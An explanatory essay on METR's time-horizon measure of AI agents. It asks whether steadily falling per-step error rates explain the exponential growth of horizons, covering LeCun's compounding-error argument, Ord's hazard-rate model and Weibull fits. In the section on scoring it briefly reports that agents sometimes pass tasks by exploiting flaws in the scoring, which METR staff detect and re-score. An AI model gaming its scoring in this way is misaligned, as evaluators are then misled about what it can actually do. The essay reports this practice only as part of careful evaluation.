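# Can steadily falling error rates explain the exponential growth of AI agents' time horizons?

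## What is a time horizon?

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it, so an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take such a person two hours. The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and has become a standard way to describe how fast AI agents are improving.

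Here, an AI agent is a language model plus a program, called a scaffold, that lets it act. A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold gives it tools, such as a command line for running code, and feeds the results back to it. One attempt at a task can take many rounds of this, ending when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or the amount of text.

METR measures agents by length of task because benchmarks, the usual way to measure AI, are hard to use for comparing models released years apart. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Models score near zero at first and get nearly everything right a few years later, so comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025 meant comparing scores on different tests. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein described the aim as a single vertical axis on which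 models from many years could all appear. The time a task takes a human can serve as that axis because it applies equally well to a question that takes seconds and a job that takes a day.

### The tasks, and the people who time them

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single actions that take a software developer between one and thirty seconds. Another 97 are software jobs of one minute to thirty hours, and the last seven are machine-learning research problems with a fixed rating of eight hours. Four examples give the range:

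| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Say which of four files (run.sh, run.txt, run.py, run.md) is a shell script, a list of commands for the computer |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from example files |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without losing any function |

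Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

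METR measures the human time of a task by paying people to do it and timing them. For the original paper, professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, made over 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the square root of the product of two times, the cube root of the product of three, and so on. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours, while an ordinary average would be two and a half. Using the geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure.

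This calculation leaves out failed attempts, which probably makes some tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failures and found that time horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but their growth rate hardly changed. The longest tasks often have no human timings. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, 31 were eight hours or longer. METR had human timings for only five of these, and the other 26 lengths are estimates.

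Human time also measures length more than difficulty. Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP interview, pointed out that solving a simple differential equation may take people who know how about as long as multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wanted to factor expertise out. He described the intuition behind human time as something like the number of actions a task requires, but called this idea mushy and hard to operationalize. Treating a long task as a task with many steps relies on this intuition, and the fit is loose. One of the long tasks asks for a collision in a modified version of an old hashing algorithm (two inputs that the algorithm turns into the same output), and Rein thought it demanded expertise more than a long series of actions.

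### From attempts to a curve

The agents then attempt the same tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the humans. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a sliding scale, an attempt succeeds when it reaches a score that matches human performance. METR's staff also look for attempts in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and re-score them.

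The result for each agent is a set of data points, one per task, giving the task's human time and the share of the agent's attempts that succeeded. METR uses these points to estimate the agent's success curve, which is its probability of success as a function of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the curve as the average chance of success over tasks of a given human time, for some stated population of tasks. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

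Some assumption about the form of the curve is necessary, since no agent attempts enough tasks at each length to trace it directly. METR uses a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time. Writing *t* for the human time of a task, its formula amounts to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* and *β* are two numbers that METR fits separately for each agent. Setting *t* = *h* gives *p* = 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The exponent *β* governs how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Using the logarithm means that the step from one minute to two counts for as much as the step from one hour to two, which is sensible for tasks that run from one second to thirty hours. The fitting procedure picks the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most probable, and it gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

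The formula is easier to handle in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)<sup>*β*</sup>. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% time horizon is the length at which (*h*/*t*)<sup>*β*</sup> = 4, or

$$t_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is an example. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's original figures for it, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. So *h* is 137 minutes, and the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 137/25, about 5.5, which gives *β* = ln 4 / ln 5.5, or roughly 0.81. Together, *h* and *β* determine the whole curve. GPT-5's predicted success rate is 98% on a one-minute task, 66% on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task, and each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of success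 by about 0.57.

The ratio between the two horizons depends only on *β*. GPT-5's ratio is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across their models, which corresponds to values of *β* between about 0.77 and 1.

The logistic form comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics that psychologists use to score exams. METR did not derive it from an account of how agents fail, and it does not fit the data perfectly. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and because the logistic curve predicts near-certain success there, a few such failures flatten the entire fit. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) refitted the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this record was strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12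 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so they are not independent measurements.

Nguyen and Fithian found another irregularity when they fitted a more flexible curve to the data. Tasks hardly get harder for AI as human time increases from about 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

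The figures are also imprecise because there are few tasks and the estimates depend on which ones are chosen. The 95% confidence interval around GPT-5's original estimate ran from about 1 hour to 4 hours 40 minutes. After METR revised its task suite, the estimate for GPT-5 rose to 3 hours 34 minutes.

A 50% time horizon of two hours could describe an agent that has an even chance on every two-hour task, or one that always solves half of such tasks and never solves the other half. METR reports that GPT-5 falls in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

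### What the number does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the work would take a human, not how long the agent can work on its own. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. An agent could therefore run all night and still have a horizon of ten minutes. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can write in one go a program that a person would build up by trial and error.

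An agent's time horizon also depends on the set of tasks used to measure it. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, partly because a program can check the answers. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen and clicking on things, where poor perception holds the models back.

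Even within software, time horizons depend heavily on which people are timed. The professionals METR times start each task without prior experience of it, as a new contractor would. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix real issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI agents succeeded on those issues as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds to well under a working day for an experienced employee.

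The tasks also have clear instructions and a definite criterion of success. METR has recently tried to broaden their range. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an update published in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. Models were weaker on work that required judgment. For example, when asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

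### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is the stretch in which it multiplies by two. If the longest time horizon at some starting date is *H*₀ and the doubling time is *D*, then after a time *T* the longest horizon is

$$H(T) = H_0 \cdot 2^{T/D}$$

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, this is a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes it steeper. For time horizons, *T* is calendar time, measured by the models' release dates, not the hours a task takes.

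Kwa and colleagues estimate a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or between eleven and twelve doublings. The models released in between lie close to a straight line on the logarithmic chart, with a doubling time of about seven months. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the method doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so the exponential trend is a finding about the models rather than a result of the method.

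METR remarked in its summary of results, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. It is unclear why the length of the tasks agents can finish grows exponentially with release date. One proposed explanation is that a long task is a chain of steps, any of which can go wrong, and that each new generation of models cuts the chance of error at each step by a constant factor.

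## Why would fewer errors mean exponentially longer tasks?

The explanation rests on a short calculation. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, and an agent gets each one wrong with the same probability ε, the per-step error rate. Suppose also that a mistake on one step makes mistakes on the others neither more nor less likely, and that the agent never repairs a mistake, so a single one fails the whole task. The agent then completes the task only if it gets every step right. It gets one step right with probability 1 − ε, and because the steps are independent, the probabilities multiply:

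$$P(n) = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

An agent with a 1% error rate completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and fewer than 1% of five-hundred-step tasks.

The horizon at a success level *q* is the number of steps at which this probability has dropped to *q*. Setting (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> = *q* and taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − ε) = ln *q*, so

$$n_q = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

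Both logarithms are negative, which makes the ratio positive. When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is very close to −ε, and the formula simplifies to

$$n_q \approx \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\varepsilon}$$

For the 50% horizon, the numerator is ln 2, about 0.69. The horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so an error rate of 1% gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and an error rate of 0.1% gives about 693.

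Now suppose each generation of models multiplies the error rate by the same number *c*, which is below 1. After *g* generations the error rate is ε₀*c*<sup>*g*</sup>, where ε₀ is the rate at the start, and the horizon is

$$n_q(g) \approx \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\varepsilon_0\, c^{\,g}} = n_q(0)\left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^{g}$$

So the horizon grows exponentially, by a factor of 1/*c* per generation. It doubles when (1/*c*)<sup>*g*</sup> = 2, which takes *g* = ln 2 / ln(1/*c*) generations. That is one generation if each halves the error rate, and about three if each removes a fifth of the errors. To match the seven-month doubling time that METR measured, models released four months apart would each have to make about a third fewer errors than the one before.

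The exponential growth in horizons from one generation of agents to the next comes entirely from the assumption that *c* stays constant. The horizon is roughly a constant divided by ε, so how it grows depends on how ε falls. Errors also compound within a task, so any one agent's success rate decays exponentially as tasks get longer, but that compounding does not cause the exponential growth in horizons.

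### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

The table shows four generations, each with half the error rate of the last.

| Step accuracy | Error rate | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 13.5 | 4.4 | 7.7% |
| 97.5% | 2.5% | 27.4 | 8.8 | 28% |
| 98.75% | 1.25% | 55.1 | 17.7 | 53% |

Step accuracy rises by 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25. Someone who tracked only that column would conclude that progress was running out, yet the horizon doubles every time. (It slightly more than doubles, because ln(1 − ε) is not exactly −ε. The excess disappears as errors get rarer.)

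Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, while the time horizon has no upper limit, and which of the two matters depends on how people use the model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical software engineers. One checks the agent's work at regular intervals and wants it to be right each time, while the other wants to hand over the longest job possible. Suppose one model has 99% step accuracy and another has 99.9%. If the first engineer checks after every five steps, the work is right 95% of the time with the first model and 99.5% with the second, which leaves little room for improvement. For the second engineer, the better model can take on jobs ten times as long, and another tenfold cut in errors would make them ten times longer again.

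### The size of a step

A software task has no natural unit of work. A step could be a line of code, a command or an hour's effort, and a result that depended on the choice would be worth little. The philosopher Toby Ord showed that it need not. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced the per-step error rate with a constant hazard rate, the chance of failure per minute of human time given no failure so far. Write λ for the hazard rate, and cut a task of *t* minutes into steps of *s* minutes each. The agent gets through one step with probability *e*<sup>−λ*s*</sup>, and there are *t*/*s* steps, so its chance of success is

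$$S(t) = \left(e^{-\lambda s}\right)^{t/s} = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The step size *s* cancels, so the risk doesn't depend on how the work is divided. In Ord's example, one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, and a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks all have the same risk.

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has a hazard rate of ln 2 / 60, or about 1.2% per minute. Its error rate is 1.1% per step if each step lasts one minute, and 10.9% if each step lasts ten. A per-step error rate is therefore meaningless without the step size, and comparing two generations of models requires steps of the same size.

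The time horizon in this version is exactly *t*<sub>*q*</sub> = ln(1/*q*)/λ. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, the horizon at every success level doubles every seven months. This would explain why Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time for 50% horizons (212 days) and 80% horizons (213 days). The formula also fixes the ratios between horizons. An agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Beyond that, each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) makes the horizon ten times shorter, so with a seven-month doubling time, agents would reach the same task length about two years later. Measured 80% horizons are only a quarter to a sixth of 50% horizons, so the constant hazard rate is at best an approximation.

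Ord also uses the model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. On this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two.

### From an objection to an explanation

The formula is best known as an argument that language models cannot work. Its most prominent advocate is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta and New York University. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) defined *e* as the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which goes to zero as answers get longer. LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that only a major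 redesign would fix them. He had shown a similar slide in a debate in March 2023. LeCun (2025) repeated the argument in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* in September 2025, a month after the release of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of over two hours. The one addition was a note that the formula assumes independent errors.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, finds nothing wrong with the algebra. But the argument assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token and impossible to undo, and those assumptions need testing. Under them, a 1% error rate per token gives a 50% chance of a mistake within about 70 tokens, the length of a short paragraph, and a 0.1% rate gives the same chance within about 700. Models regularly produce correct programs much longer than 700 tokens.

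One reason is that a token makes a poor step. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), grammar and context all but settle most tokens, and errors concentrate in a minority of key tokens where the model really has to choose. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key, the chance of a correct answer is roughly

$$P \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{\,n-k}$$

where *e*<sub>key</sub> is the error rate on key tokens and *e*<sub>non</sub> the much lower rate on the rest. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 50 key ones, with a 1% error rate on those and none elsewhere. The answer is then correct 61% of the time. A uniform 1% error rate would make it correct about once in 23,000 attempts. Errors still compound here, but over decisions rather than words.

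LeCun conceded on Twitter that training can make *e* smaller, though never zero, and the optimistic argument starts from there. If *e* stays fixed, the success rate falls toward zero as tasks get longer. But the same equation also implies that if *e* keeps shrinking toward zero, the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate grows without limit.

The optimistic version appeared in a 2025 online forum discussion, as a reply to people who thought that scaling up AI would stop being worthwhile. On benchmarks of short questions, each multiplication of training computation tends to add only a fixed amount to accuracy. The reply was that most of the economic value lies in long tasks, where small gains in accuracy matter far more. Raising step accuracy from 98% to 99% makes little difference on a single question, but it raises success on a hundred-step task from 13% to 37%. A commenter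 then fixed the success rate and solved for the length, which gives the horizon formula above. Participants also offered this as an explanation of METR's exponential trend, but accuracy that rises by a fixed amount each year would make the horizon grow faster than exponentially.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the argument into a formal result, which they call Proposition 1. They assume that step accuracy *p* is constant and independent across steps, and that the model never corrects itself, and they note that these are much the same assumptions as LeCun's. The horizon at success rate *s* is then

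$$H_s(p) = \left\lceil \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole step. Since *p* = 1 − ε, this is the formula derived earlier. They also work out how sensitive the 50% horizon is to accuracy. Near perfect accuracy, a small gain Δ*p* lengthens it by about

$$\Delta H_{0.5} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{(1-p)^2}\,\Delta p$$

Because of the square in the denominator, an extra tenth of a percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.07 steps to the horizon of a model with 90% accuracy, and about 7 steps to that of a model with 99% accuracy.

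Sinha and colleagues then calculate the step accuracy needed for the horizon to keep doubling steadily. If the horizon starts at one step, the required accuracy after *t* doublings is 2<sup>−1/2<sup>*t*</sup></sup>. That is 50% at the start, then 71%, 84% and 92%. After ten doublings, when the horizon is 1,024 steps, it is 99.93%. Benchmark scores that seem to be levelling off are therefore compatible with horizons that keep doubling. Sinha and colleagues offer the two assumptions only as an illustration, and their own experiments found that step accuracy falls as a task goes on.

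### Three ways for errors to fall

The horizon grows exponentially only if the error rate falls by a constant factor with each generation. People might also call progress steady if the error rate fell by a constant amount or towards some minimum, but the consequences are very different. The table below compares three error rates that start at 10%. With each generation, the first halves, the second drops by two percentage points, and in the third, only the part above a floor of 2% halves. Each cell gives the error rate and the 50% horizon in steps.

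| Generation | Constant factor | Constant amount | Floor at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10%: 6.6 | 10%: 6.6 | 10%: 6.6 |
| 1 | 5%: 13.5 | 8%: 8.3 | 6%: 11.2 |
| 2 | 2.5%: 27.4 | 6%: 11.2 | 4%: 17.0 |
| 3 | 1.25%: 55.1 | 4%: 17.0 | 3%: 22.8 |
| 4 | 0.63%: 110.6 | 2%: 34.3 | 2.5%: 27.4 |
| 5 | 0.31%: 221.5 | 0%: infinite | 2.25%: 30.5 |

If the error rate falls by a constant amount each generation, the horizon reaches infinity at a finite date. The first halving, from 10% to 5%, takes two and a half generations. Each later halving takes half as long as the one before, so the horizon doubles infinitely many times within five generations. Up to generation 3, however, this pattern gives the shortest horizons in the table.

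Kwa and colleagues think an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can do anything people can, would have no limit on the length of task it could finish. The trend would therefore have to become faster than exponential before such an AI arrived. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* counters that an agent with any chance of an unrecoverable error will fail at a long enough task. This is clearly true in the chain-of-steps model, where an infinite horizon requires ε to be exactly zero. The error rate could fall by constant amounts for a while, but if the agent still makes occasional errors, the decline must slow before the rate reaches zero.

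Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model with a setting for this. At 1, growth is exponential. At the default of 0.92, each doubling takes 92% as much progress as the last, so all future doublings together take 1/(1 − 0.92), or 12.5, times as much as the first. The constant-amount column corresponds to a setting of 0.5, which bends the curve far more sharply. Yet even moving the setting from 0.92 to 1 postpones the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045, according to the same essay. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes this sensitivity, noting that the same setting could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

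A floor on the error rate has the opposite effect, because a floor of *f* limits the 50% horizon to about ln 2 / *f*. That is 34 steps for the 2% floor in the table and 693 steps for a floor of 0.1%. A low floor would also be hard to detect early. With a 0.1% floor and the same starting point, the error rate stays within 7% of pure halving for the first three generations, so the horizons would look like ordinary exponential growth.

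The task itself may set a floor on the error rate. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. No model can exceed this ceiling, whatever its size. Formal proofs and fully specified code have no such limit. Vaguely specified code has one until somebody supplies the missing details, and creative writing always has one because readers disagree about what is good. Majumdar measures the ceiling in units of information, so it does not convert directly into a number of steps. Still, the error floor should be lowest on clearly specified tasks like METR's, so unbroken exponential growth on those tasks would not rule out a plateau in vaguer work.

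### Running the argument backwards

If the horizon is ln(1/*q*)/λ, then the hazard rate λ is ln(1/*q*) divided by the horizon, so each measured horizon implies a hazard rate. The 110-minute horizon of o3 implies a rate of 0.63% per minute, and GPT-2's implied rate is 3,300 times higher. Across the models in between, the implied hazard rate falls by a roughly constant factor per year, as the explanation requires.

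Each of those hazard rates is calculated by inverting a horizon, so within the model, exponentially growing horizons are equivalent to error rates that fall by a constant factor each year. Any history of horizons would have fitted the model. If horizons had grown by equal amounts each year, the same calculation would have produced an error rate falling in proportion to one over the number of years, and the fit would have been just as good. METR's trend therefore cannot show that the chain-of-steps account is correct. If we assume that it is, the trend shows how error rates must have fallen, and explaining the exponential growth of horizons requires explaining why error rates fall by a constant factor.

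The calculation also doesn't specify what counts as an error. Suppose an agent makes no random mistakes but cannot do certain kinds of step, which make up a share *u* of all steps. If a task consists of *n* steps drawn at random, the agent's average success rate is (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same formula as before. Halving the share of steps the agent cannot do doubles the horizon, just as halving its rate of random mistakes would.

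Evidence for the account has to come from outside the trend, either from error rates that researchers measure directly on single steps or from the way one agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Under a constant hazard rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks should complete 64% of two-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks. This prediction can be tested against measured success rates. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a success curve compares different tasks, so its shape depends both on how the risk changes during a task and on how much riskier some tasks are than others. Separating these effects requires repeated runs of the same agent on the same task.

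## Must the chance of failure be constant through a task?

Ord proposed the constant hazard rate in May 2025 as a rough description of real AI agents. An agent 50 minutes into an hour-long task would be as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, and METR's 50% time horizon would be that half-life.

Ord added an exponential curve to each of METR's charts of how six agents' success rates fall with task length, to compare it with METR's logistic curve. The exponential fitted better for some agents and worse for others. Ord thought the two curves fitted about equally well overall, and preferred the exponential because it has one parameter per agent instead of two. He did not compare the fits statistically, but said that someone should.

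Ord's main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. If its hazard were constant, its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes, its 99% horizon would be 51 seconds, and it would succeed on 25% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon. METR estimated the 80% horizon at 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

The success rates of people who attempted METR's tasks did not fit a constant hazard. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the human curve pools people of different ability, which alone can make success fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

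### A hazard that falls

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, wrote that his hypothesis was probably wrong. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data using the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for modelling how long things last. Its success curve and hazard rate are

$$S(t) = e^{-(\lambda t)^k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{hazard}(t) = k\lambda(\lambda t)^{k-1}$$

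The number λ sets the curve's scale, and *k* sets its shape. Halving λ stretches the curve to twice its length. If *k* = 1, the hazard is λ at every minute, which is Ord's original model. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail later.

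Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model. Ord gives the typical value as about 0.6, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* gives Hamilton's range for the strongest models as 0.6 to 0.9. For humans, *k* was about 0.37. A curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as one without it, so Ord did not count the better fit as decisive. He was convinced because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model.

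An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has a 1.2% chance of failing in each minute if the hazard is constant. With a shape of *k* = 0.6, the hazard is 3.6% per minute at the one-minute mark, 1.4% after ten minutes and 0.7% after an hour. The agent then does worse than Ord's original model predicts on tasks shorter than an hour and better on longer ones. The table compares three shapes for the same 50% horizon.

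| Shape | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | Success at twice the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon | 80% horizon is shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 25% | 0.1% | 3.1 times |
| *k* = 0.6 (typical model) | 84% | 35% | 6% | 6.6 times |
| *k* = 0.37 (humans) | 74% | 41% | 20% | 21 times |

A low *k* therefore raises an agent's chance of success on tasks well beyond its horizon and lowers it on tasks well short of it.

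As models improved, λ got smaller but *k* changed little. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to be an exception, because it had an excellent 50% horizon but an average 80% horizon, which is what a human-like *k* would produce. The fit instead gave it an ordinary *k* and a human-like λ. This puzzled Ord, who suspected that there was too little data on any individual model.

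### Checking the shape against the 80% horizon

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons offers a simple check, because λ cancels out of it:

$$\frac{t_{50}}{t_{80}} = \left(\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.25}\right)^{1/k} \approx 3.1^{1/k}$$

Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio of four to six. A constant hazard gives 3.1, which is too small, and *k* = 0.6 gives 6.6, which is slightly too large. Shapes between about 0.63 and 0.82 reproduce the measured range. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average slope of its logistic curves as about 0.6 per doubling of task length, which works out to a ratio of 5. (That 0.6 measures a change in log-odds, and its resemblance to the Weibull *k* is a coincidence.)

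The check favours a falling hazard, but not strongly, because errors in the human times flatten the fitted curve and exaggerate the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If METR has recorded a four-hour task as taking one hour, an agent that fails it seems to be failing a short task. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated correction lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon from about 1 hour 10 minutes to 1 hour 16 minutes, which reduced the ratio between them from about 10 to 6. METR warns that the size of this correction is very uncertain.

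Other analyses of the same data disagree by much more. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. This put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but at 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. In the comments on the post, a statistician who works with METR replied that his statistical model, which also allowed for such differences, gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's result was so low partly because it included tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated.

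Success rates on a separate set of problems fit a constant hazard more closely. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. They measured each problem's human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest solution times, and sorted the problems into six groups by that time. A constant hazard implies that the logarithm of a model's success rate falls in a straight line as human time increases, starting from 100% success at a human time of zero. For the median of 22 model configurations, such a line explained 92% of the variation between groups. The fitted half-lives ranged from 7 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro to about 4 hours for GPT-5.4.

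Holmes and Schmitt also let the line start wherever it fitted best. If the hazard fell during a task, success would drop steeply at first and then level off, so the line would start below 100%. The median starting point was 106%. This evidence is weak, because each line had at most six points and they dropped any group in which a model solved nothing. They also doubt that Project Euler suits the theory, because solving a problem usually depends on finding one mathematical idea, after which little can go wrong. Success can evidently fall exponentially with the time a human needs even when the work is not a long chain of similar steps.

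### Does the risk fall within each task?

A success curve can show a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on the harder half of tasks and 4 hours on the easier half. It succeeds at 45% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard, that would imply 20% success at two hours, but the agent succeeds at 36%. It fails nearly all the hard tasks at both lengths, and the easy ones carry little risk per minute, so the second hour looks much safer than the first.

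METR's data could easily contain such a mixture, since tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that any Weibull curve with *k* of 1 or less, and any METR-style curve with *β* of 1 or less, could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. The hazard could even rise within every task. In a simulation where each task had a constant hazard but difficulty varied a lot, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, close to the values that changed Ord's mind. The human value of 0.37 has the further problem of pooling different people.

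Repeated attempts at the same task can help to separate the two explanations. An agent that must succeed at a one-hour task twice in a row faces twice the accumulated risk of a single attempt. If the hazard is constant, one attempt at a two-hour task carries the same risk. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour adds less risk than the first, so a task must be longer than two hours to be equally risky. If the hazard rises, the equally risky task is shorter than two hours.

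When *Within-task hazards of AI agents* applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. On METR's larger 2026 task suite, the equally risky task was typically about 1.6 times as long, which points to a rising hazard. In the original data, the 95% intervals for all five of the strongest models were entirely on the rising side, even when the comparison used only attempts launched at different times. But on the larger suite, none of the strongest models' intervals were entirely on that side when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on.

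The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It also treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour. The apparent rise in the chance of failure could come from errors that accumulate within a run, or from long tasks being harder per minute. Even so, Hamilton's fits now look like weak evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

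### Horizons at every success level grow together

The growth of time horizons does not depend on settling this. Suppose that progress changes only the scale of the success curve and leaves its shape alone. For the Weibull curve, the horizon at success level *q* is

$$t_q = \frac{\left(\ln(1/q)\right)^{1/k}}{\lambda}$$

The numerator depends on the success level and the curve's shape, but not on the date. If λ halves every seven months, the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons therefore all double every seven months. The same holds for any curve that progress only stretches along the task-length axis, including METR's logistic curve with a fixed *β*. A different shape changes the ratios between the horizons but not how fast they grow.

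The measured trends fit this well. In the later version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues revised the doubling times slightly, to 207 days for 50% horizons and 204 days for 80% horizons. Over six years, that three-day difference would narrow the gap between the two horizons by only about a tenth, which is well within the margin of error.

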